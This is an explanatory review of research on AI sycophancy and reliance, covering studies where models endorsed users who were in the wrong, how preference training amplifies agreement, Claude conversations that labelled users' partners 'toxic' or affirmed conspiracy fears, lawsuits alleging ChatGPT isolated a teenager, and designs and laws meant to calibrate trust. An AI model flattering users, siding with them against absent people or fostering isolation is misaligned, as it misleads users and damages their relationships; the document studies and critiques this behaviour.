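AI models often support people whom others would criticise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of them.

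Hearing only one side can't fully explain this, because the Reddit readers also had only the writer's account. The models were sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily with the user.

The rate is lower in ordinary use, where the user is often not in the wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Users asked for personal guidance in roughly 38,000 of them, and 12 per cent of those were about relationships. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all the guidance conversations but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Sycophantic conversations about relationships therefore made up fewer than 1 in 500 of the 639,000.

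Users can also push an assistant into agreeing. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of guidance conversations where the user objected to something it had written, and in 9 per cent of the rest. Users objected most often in conversations about relationships. The patient might get a balanced answer at first, complain that it is unfair to her, and then get the answer she wanted.

### How training on approval produces agreement

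Companies often train assistants on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The company then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised version, the chance that the trained assistant gives a particular answer is proportional to

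original chance × *e*<sup>*β* × score</sup>,

where *β* is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose that before this training, an assistant agrees with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. In the usual model of such choices, agreement scores higher than correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained assistant agrees with mistaken users 39 per cent of the time if *β* is 1 and 76 per cent of the time if *β* is 5, so a slight preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the assistant.

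The same process could reduce sycophancy if raters preferred corrections. If they did so by the same margin, a *β* of 5 would cut agreement to about 5 per cent. In computer experiments, however, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher.

### What agreement does to a conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how agreement affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table compares the responses of people who got agreement with those of people who got criticism.

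| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with an "AI" or "human" label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, in a live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the live conversations, agreement lowered participants' willingness to make such repairs by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages written to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

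Participants often described the agreeable assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. Agreement also had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. So if the patient turns to an assistant for a neutral opinion, she may take its support as an impartial judgment of her sister.

Agreement doesn't necessarily have more influence when it comes from a machine. In the second experiment, identical replies had similar effects whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them, although they trusted the "human" replies more. A friend who always took the patient's side might do just as much harm. But if friends respond like Reddit readers, they take someone's side less often than AI models do, and they aren't available all day.

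Participants also trusted the assistant more when it agreed with them. In the first and third experiments, they rated its competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. This added trust came from the assistant's answers, not from distrust of other people.

These results are limited evidence for the loop. The researchers asked participants whether they were right and what they would do next, not how much they trusted the other person. They also compared agreeing responses with critical ones, without a neutral group, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

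### Does distrust grow?

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an agreeable or a neutral assistant. The agreeable one didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing the third step, and the result is evidence against the loop. If the two groups were of equal size, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. But it covered only one conversation. It also measured blame, and the patient could stop confiding in her sister without blaming her for the argument.

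A longer experiment by the same researchers tested the fourth step. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an assistant in 12 sessions or were in a control group that didn't use one. The researchers set up the assistant to agree with users, stay neutral or challenge them, and chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

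People with the agreeable assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral assistant. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of people with the agreeable assistant would be less satisfied than the average person with the neutral one. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them.

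Distrust therefore doesn't seem necessary for the fourth step. The researchers' analysis suggests that people moved towards the agreeable assistant mainly because they felt understood by it. Social satisfaction fell most where the assistant came closest to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. This is the contrast effect in reverse, since an assistant that always seems understanding can make a sister seem like hard work by comparison.

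In another of their experiments, with 592 people, a single conversation had a small effect of this kind. After talking to the agreeable assistant, participants expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. If the patient feels this way, her sister loses the chance to give her side.

People may choose this kind of assistant even when they have alternatives. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

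### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Experiments like these can't show how often assistants turn users against someone in real life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Who's in Charge?*, which analyzes 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace the user's values with the assistant's, or lead to actions the user wouldn't endorse.

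Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers used other Claude models to classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so the percentages are approximate.

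Some of the riskiest conversations look like the first two steps of the loop. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the users to leave. When a conversation risked giving someone false beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who suspected that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against them.

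But a harsh verdict can be right. Some users described violence at home, and a violent partner deserves less trust. This is one reason the analysis measured only potential harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets ending a friendship may never go back and tell the assistant.

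Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others, which suggests that training on user approval could encourage such conversations. However, when the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

The direction of cause is also unclear. Among users who relied heavily on Claude, about a quarter seemed to have no working support from other people. They may have lost that support because they relied on an assistant, or turned to an assistant because they had nobody else. A study of single conversations can't show which explanation is right.

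Some families allege in court that chatbots isolated their relatives from them. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had displaced his relationships with his family and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility in November. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that month, some with similar allegations about isolation. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. Even if true, they concern people in severe distress and don't show what happens to most users.

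### Trust between people when AI is involved

AI can also affect trust between people when someone uses it to deal with others. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs for real money. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides how much to give back. Sometimes ChatGPT made the decision for one player, who still received the winnings.

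When another person was deciding, 74 per cent of players handed over the money, compared with 62 per cent when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. Players also cooperated less and made less generous offers when they knew it was ChatGPT, even though a real person bore the loss. They trusted the machine less than they trusted a stranger, which is the opposite of what deferred trust would predict.

The researchers also let some players secretly pass their decisions to ChatGPT, which they did 41 per cent of the time. Their partners expected this but treated them no worse than players they knew were making their own decisions. Suspecting that someone was using AI did not reduce trust, at least in one-off games.

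Those players had little chance to learn how ChatGPT behaves. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had 675 people play repeated rounds. In each round, one player could invest 10 points in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the candidate decided how many to return. In some groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average, and the human candidates in those groups returned about 11.

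When players didn't know that some candidates were bots, they chose humans and bots about equally often. They also gave people credit for the bots' generosity. By the last round, they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but those candidates offered 9.7. Hidden AI therefore made players trust other people too much.

When the researchers labelled the bots, players chose humans 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds but 42 per cent of the time in the last five. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer version of the research, reports the same pattern across three experiments with 975 people.

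The labels didn't significantly change how much players overestimated people. They mainly helped players notice how many points the bots returned. People can therefore switch from human partners to AI because they have learned that the AI treats them better, without thinking any worse of humans. But the bots had nothing to lose by returning points, and an AI that returns more points doesn't necessarily give better advice.

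### Losing practice in judging people

In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could damage people's ability to judge whom to trust. They worry partly that people who rely on a model to think for them will lose the critical skills these judgements require. For example, if the patient always asks an assistant what her sister meant, she may get worse at working it out herself.

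They also argue that language models make some signs of trustworthiness less informative. A thoughtful reference letter used to show that the referee had taken time over it, but a model can now write one in 30 seconds. People rely on reviews to learn how a business has treated others, but anyone can generate convincing fake ones. This would make it harder to judge people, even for someone who has never used an assistant and has lost no skill at it.

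The argument about signals is easier to accept, because it requires only that people can't tell writing that took little effort from careful writing. Powers and colleagues also suggest ways to respond to the problem: employers could telephone referees, and universities could hold oral examinations. Their argument about skill is a prediction without data. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, similarly warn that habits people form with language models may spread into their relationships with each other.

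Researchers could use the investment game to test for lost skill. For ten rounds, they could let half of the players ask an assistant which candidate to trust, then have everyone choose alone. If relying on the assistant weakens judgement, the players who used it should be worse than the others at predicting how much each candidate will return.

If many people asked assistants whom to trust, the models' standards for judging people would matter. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions in social dilemmas. They then used a mathematical model to explore how much people would cooperate if they judged each other by the same standards. This modelling is theoretical, so it shows only what could happen to cooperation.

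### Could assistants improve relationships?

An assistant could instead ask the patient how the conversation looked to her sister. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often than critical ones, and that critical replies led to more apologies. But every participant got advice of some kind, so the experiments don't show whether a critical assistant is better for a relationship than no assistant.

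Taking the user's side isn't inevitable either. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version in relationship conversations. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had already been sycophantic, which made it harder for the new model to change course.

Many people who consult an assistant also consult other people. In 22 per cent of the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, users mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. As with the patients who asked AI about their symptoms and then saw a doctor, it isn't clear whether the assistant encouraged this. Encouragement doesn't always work. Some of the most dependent users in Sharma and colleagues' analysis avoided other support even though Claude had recommended it.

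Practical help can also go wrong. Some users in the same analysis sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it, and some of them told Claude, "It wasn't me." An assistant might help the patient understand her sister and still write an apology that her sister finds insincere.

Three weeks is too short to show whether any of these effects build up. The assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also kept no memory of earlier sessions. An assistant that remembered every complaint about the sister might have a stronger effect, for better or worse. A study that followed both people in a relationship for a year would be more informative. Researchers could randomly give one of them an agreeable assistant, a balanced one or none, and regularly ask both how much they trust each other. The other person's answers would be particularly useful, because that person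 wouldn't have talked to the assistant.

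## Which designs and rules keep reliance in line with accuracy?

People's reliance on an AI follows its accuracy more closely when they find out whether its earlier answers were right, or when it gives them reasons for doubt while their trust is high. In a small trial, people with high trust switched to the AI's wrong answer 42 per cent of the time when it gave them reasons for doubt, compared with 56 per cent when it didn't. General warnings and confidence labels do much less. Chatbot laws mostly deal with emotional dependence or with making clear that a chatbot is a machine, so they do little about wrong answers to ordinary questions.

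Researchers have mostly tried these measures on people in general, not on people who distrust doctors or teachers, so we can only infer their value for that group from how each measure works. A useful measure makes people reject far more wrong answers than right ones, rather than just making them use the assistant less.

### Feedback on past accuracy

Feedback lets people compare an assistant's answers with what turned out to be true. Jones and colleagues found that an AI's record of mistakes made people less likely to follow it, but only if they learned the correct answers.

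Feedback on even one answer can greatly change how much people trust a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right. Among those whose screenshot included a sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

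This measure should suit someone who distrusts people, because she can judge the assistant by results instead of trusting anyone's word. But she has to believe the results. If the exhausted patient thinks her clinic hides its mistakes, a normal blood test from an independent laboratory might convince her that the assistant was wrong about her thyroid, when one from the clinic's own laboratory may not. The assistant could also ask her a month later what the test showed, and keep a list of its right and wrong answers for her to see. The list would leave out questions that never got a clear answer.

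### Stated uncertainty

An assistant can show its uncertainty with a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure", so that people know which answers to check. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79 per cent thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice.

The effect is small, however. In the experiment, participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those with a low-confidence signal. The researchers assigned these signals regardless of whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence signal made wrong answers look better too. Participants rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same margin (3.77 compared with 3.62), even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

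People also interpret confidence differently. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed uncertainty scores don't necessarily help people answer more accurately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Those who saw scores were right 62 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who saw none.

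Some of the scores even seemed to encourage reliance. Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent. Scoring each step reduced how often people clicked a link to check, from 56 to 32 per cent of questions. People may have taken the diagram of scored steps for a check. The scores also depended on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which are often too low.

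How an assistant words its uncertainty may matter more than how much detail it gives. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

Someone who left a doctor because he seemed too sure of himself might trust an assistant more overall because it admits doubt. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a low-confidence label as a sign that the makers were at least trying to be open. That impression would be harmless if it led her to check the doubtful answers, but harmful if it led her to stop checking the confident ones.

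### Linked sources

Links to sources make an AI's answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people deal with wrong answers from AI. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

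Outside experiments, people rarely open the links. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. In visits where an AI-generated summary appeared, they clicked one of its sources only 1 per cent of the time. Jaidka and Cai argue that links mainly help people who already want to check.

People who don't open links may still be impressed by the number of them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations. But more citations don't mean better ones. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and 8.5 per cent of them didn't work, compared with about 11 links and 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the systems tested, 3 to 13 per cent of links were invented. Some later models do much better.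 *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found only one broken link among 2,159 from GPT-5.4, although a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

Citing good sources may not reassure people who distrust institutions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the websites assistants cite tend to be higher-ranked than their search results as a whole. For a medical question, these will often belong to hospitals or health agencies. A link to one should reassure a patient who distrusts only her own doctor, but may do little for someone who thinks the whole profession is corrupt.

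The assistant could name the source and also show that person the evidence, such as how many people took part in a trial and what happened to them. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues liked having the relevant passage next to the claim because it saved them work. The assistant could also add a source independent of the institution she distrusts, such as a patients' charity or another country's health service. But it shouldn't choose a source just because she likes it, which would be a form of sycophancy that is harder to notice than flattery.

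### Asking for the user's own answer first

An assistant can ask people what they think before it answers. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think instead of accepting the first answer. Jaidka and Cai cite research in which such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but left people less satisfied. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant therefore has a reason not to adopt such measures.

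Answering a question before consulting the AI also offers limited protection. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did this, and many still gave up correct answers after talking to the AI. They might have done worse without answering first, but the experiments had no comparison group to test this.

Involving people more can backfire. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting them edit the agent's plan and supervise each step could improve the results, but it didn't bring their trust into line with the agent's performance, perhaps because plausible plans misled them.

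If the exhausted patient has no diagnosis to offer, the assistant could ask what she would do without its help, such as wait a week or call a pharmacist. Someone who felt ignored by her doctor may welcome the question. But she might answer "I think it's my thyroid and he missed it", and the assistant might agree because she wants it to. To prevent this, a developer could have the model assess her symptoms before it receives her theory.

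### Challenging people who trust the AI too much

A fixed warning shown to everyone seems to have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a more selective approach in *Adjust for Trust*. Participants answered 30 school science questions. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with an argument for that answer. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with an argument for the alternative, when the AI had produced one.

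The table shows the results of a trial with a real language model, Llama 3.1. The first two rows cover only questions where the participant initially disagreed with the AI.

| Trust in the AI | Result | Same behaviour for everyone | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Rejected its right answer | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Accepted its wrong answer | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Made the correct final choice | 58.4% | 67.8% |

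This is the most promising result here because people both accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. In related experiments with a simulated AI, showing the opposing argument only when trust was high worked better than showing it every time. Forcing a ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

But the trial had only 30 people in each group and used a small model. Participants also reported their trust after every question, which few people would do at home. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, their best estimates had a correlation of only about .5 with participants' own ratings.

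The method also responds to trust in the AI, not to distrust of people. Suppose the patient rates her doctor 3 and the assistant 5. She goes to the assistant first, but the method does not intervene because her rating of it falls between the two thresholds. If her disappointment with the doctor raised her rating of the assistant to 9, she would see an opposing argument. The method therefore suits people whose trust in AI has risen, but misses those who only trust it more than they trust people.

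An assistant could cover both by also asking whether she would be willing to check the answer with anyone. If she says no, she has lost the easiest way to check it, however much she trusts the assistant.

### When a warning makes things worse

A warning can lead people from AI to a less accurate source. Suppose a patient would be right 75 per cent of the time with an AI assistant and 50 per cent of the time with an online forum. If she switches to the forum because of a warning, she gets 25 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. If she instead switches to a pharmacist who is right 85 per cent of the time, she gets 10 more. Someone who distrusts health professionals is more likely to choose the forum.

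Warnings can also make people resist good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that rent control works well. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while staying truthful. It was 28 per cent less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40) when participants had first read that it was biased against their political party. The warning made participants more critical, and they wrote and argued more, but on these questions it also kept them further from what most economists believe.

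It makes more sense to warn people about a specific weakness and suggest what to do about it. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people notice its errors in three kinds of task. An assistant that is good at explaining blood tests but often underestimates emergencies could say so and give the number of an urgent-care line.

### Taking a grievance seriously

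A patient who feels dismissed by her doctor may stop reading if the assistant defends him. But if the assistant agrees that he was careless, it endorses her claim without hearing his side. In earlier experiments, this kind of agreement made people less willing to repair a relationship.

A better reply would accept her experience, leave his motives open and help with the medical problem. The assistant could say, "Two months of exhaustion is a long time, and I can see why a short appointment left you worried. I can't tell from here why he thought it was stress, but it's reasonable to ask for a thyroid test." This gives her a next step whether or not he was careless.

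An assistant shouldn't discourage a patient from complaining about her doctor just because it doesn't know his motives. If she says he refused to examine her, the assistant can explain how to get her medical records, ask for a second opinion and complain. If she describes abuse, her safety comes before being fair to someone who isn't there.

Telling someone to see her doctor is poor advice if she has just stopped trusting him. The assistant could instead offer a choice of people, depending on what she distrusts. If she doubts his knowledge, a specialist may help. If she thinks he doesn't care, she might prefer a nurse, or a doctor at another clinic. In an emergency, a list of options could cause delay, so the assistant should just tell the person to call an ambulance.

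These proposed replies and referrals have not been proven to work. A trial could randomly assign patients either to be told "see your doctor" or to be offered a choice of three people to contact, then compare how many in each group speak to a professional within a week.

### Selling an assistant as neutral

A company could attract distrustful people by advertising its assistant as having no bias or agenda, which invites the machine heuristic. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people trust AI moderators less when reminded that machines can't make subjective judgements. But neither the advertising nor the reminder shows people how accurate a particular system is.

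Claiming that an assistant is neutral can also backfire. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a short message about political bias is enough to weaken an assistant's influence, even when its information is sound. People who trust an assistant because they think it is neutral may reject its good advice along with the bad once they stop believing that.

More specific claims would be safer because people can check them. A company that makes an AI assistant for dental advice could state that it earns no commission on crowns, disclose who pays for the assistant, and report how often dentists agreed with the assistant's advice in a test.

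### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave in ChatGPT and in its services for developers. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, with examples about loneliness and relationship advice. Under this section, models should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The document also says models should not be sycophantic.

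Anthropic's constitution for its general-purpose Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The constitution also compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Such trust is appropriate if the source is reliable and the trust would change if it weren't, which is close to calibrated trust.

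These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models' actual behavior can be quite different. Anthropic itself found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships. Counting how often a model mentions friends or doctors would not be enough to test it against the documents, since a patient may ignore a referral even if she gets it every time.

### What the law requires

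The main rules differ in which assistants they cover.

| Rule | Start date | Assistants covered | Main requirement related to reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Originally August 2026 for most uses | High-risk systems | Help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | AI that interacts directly with people | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
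| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | AI that simulates a continuing human-like relationship | Tell users at the start, and at least every three hours, that it isn't human |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that it is AI if users could think it human; give known minors a reminder every three hours |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Remind users after two hours and when they show signs of dependence |

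Only Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals directly with automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. But it protects against the bias through the people who oversee a high-risk system for an organisation, such as hospital staff using AI to prioritise emergency patients. A patient asking ChatGPT about her thyroid at home has no such overseer. The article also aims to make overseers aware of the bias, but awareness can achieve little, as the results of general warnings show. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

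The New York and California laws are about companionship. Both also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and exclude chatbots that only do customer service. It is less clear whether they cover a general assistant that remembers past conversations and that some people use for company.

China's rules go further. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they prohibit AI systems from encouraging addictive use. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20 per cent said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, or generate content that panders to users excessively or damages their real relationships. But the rules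 exclude customer service, question answering, work and study tools that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. An assistant that answers only factual health questions would therefore fall outside them.

Reminders that a chatbot is a machine may not help someone who chose it because it is a machine. A legal scholar quoted by Xinhua suggests the wording "This is a machine, not a real person". Someone who thinks people are biased and machines aren't could take that as a reason to trust the chatbot.

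### A clinic's assistant for patients who distrust its staff

Suppose a clinic finds that some patients who complained about its doctors have stopped booking appointments and now ask AI about their symptoms instead. The clinic decides to offer them its own AI assistant.

The clinic would begin with a plain notice of who built the assistant, who pays for it and who can read the conversations. The notice would also describe the assistant's known weaknesses, such as underestimating emergencies, and would not call it unbiased. In California, a law in force since 2025 requires clinics to add a disclaimer to AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the messages.

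The assistant would ask about other illnesses and medicines before giving advice, and assess the symptoms before considering the patient's own theory. Each answer would quote the relevant passages from its sources, at least one of which would come from outside the clinic. Referrals would include a pharmacist and a doctor elsewhere. Once a week, patients would rate their trust in the assistant and in the staff separately. Those who rated the assistant above 8 would start seeing the best argument against its advice. A month after giving important advice, the assistant would ask how things turned out.

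The clinic would leave out confidence percentages until it had tested whether they matched the assistant's accuracy. It should also expect to be held responsible for the assistant's mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

To find out whether patients over-rely on the assistant, the clinic needs to know which answers were wrong and whether patients followed them. Patients who distrust the clinic's staff may not want them to read their conversations, so doctors from elsewhere could review them, with the patients' consent. These doctors would judge each answer without knowing whether the patient had followed it. If they found a dangerous mistake, they would have to contact the patient at once, even though this would affect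 the data.

Suppose they review 400 answers, 360 right and 40 wrong. The table compares two hypothetical measures that reduce the total number of answers patients follow by the same amount.

| Version of the assistant | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 288 of 360 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 312 |
| With opposing arguments at high trust | 280 of 360 (78%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 292 |
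| With a general warning | 270 of 360 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 292 |

The opposing arguments prevented 12 mistakes and lost 8 pieces of good advice, while the warning prevented 2 mistakes and lost 18 pieces of good advice. If the clinic counted only the total, the two measures would seem to work equally well. Satisfaction ratings would be no better as a guide. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were happier with an AI search tool even when it led them to worse decisions.

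The clinic should also look at how often patients check advice before acting on it when a mistake could do serious harm, as with a change of medicine. It could record whether they opened a source or asked a pharmacist first. If few did, that would count as over-reliance too.

To find out whether distrust plays a part, the clinic would have to compare patients who trust the staff with those who don't. Forty wrong answers are too few for this, because with 20 in each group the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points. The clinic can't deliberately give patients bad medical advice to collect more, but it could plant errors in practice cases about imaginary people. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a similar method, planting errors in an assistant's answers and recording whether they ended up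 in people's work.

With 100 patients in each group and four wrong answers per patient, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, or somewhat more because each patient tends to respond to the wrong answers in similar ways. The clinic would tell all patients beforehand that some answers might be wrong, and afterwards which ones were. It would compare how often the two groups accepted right answers and, separately, wrong ones, as in the experiment proposed earlier. If distrustful patients accepted more of both, the clinic would have to weigh the good advice they gained against the mistakes, using the assistant's real error rate and the harm each kind of mistake could do.
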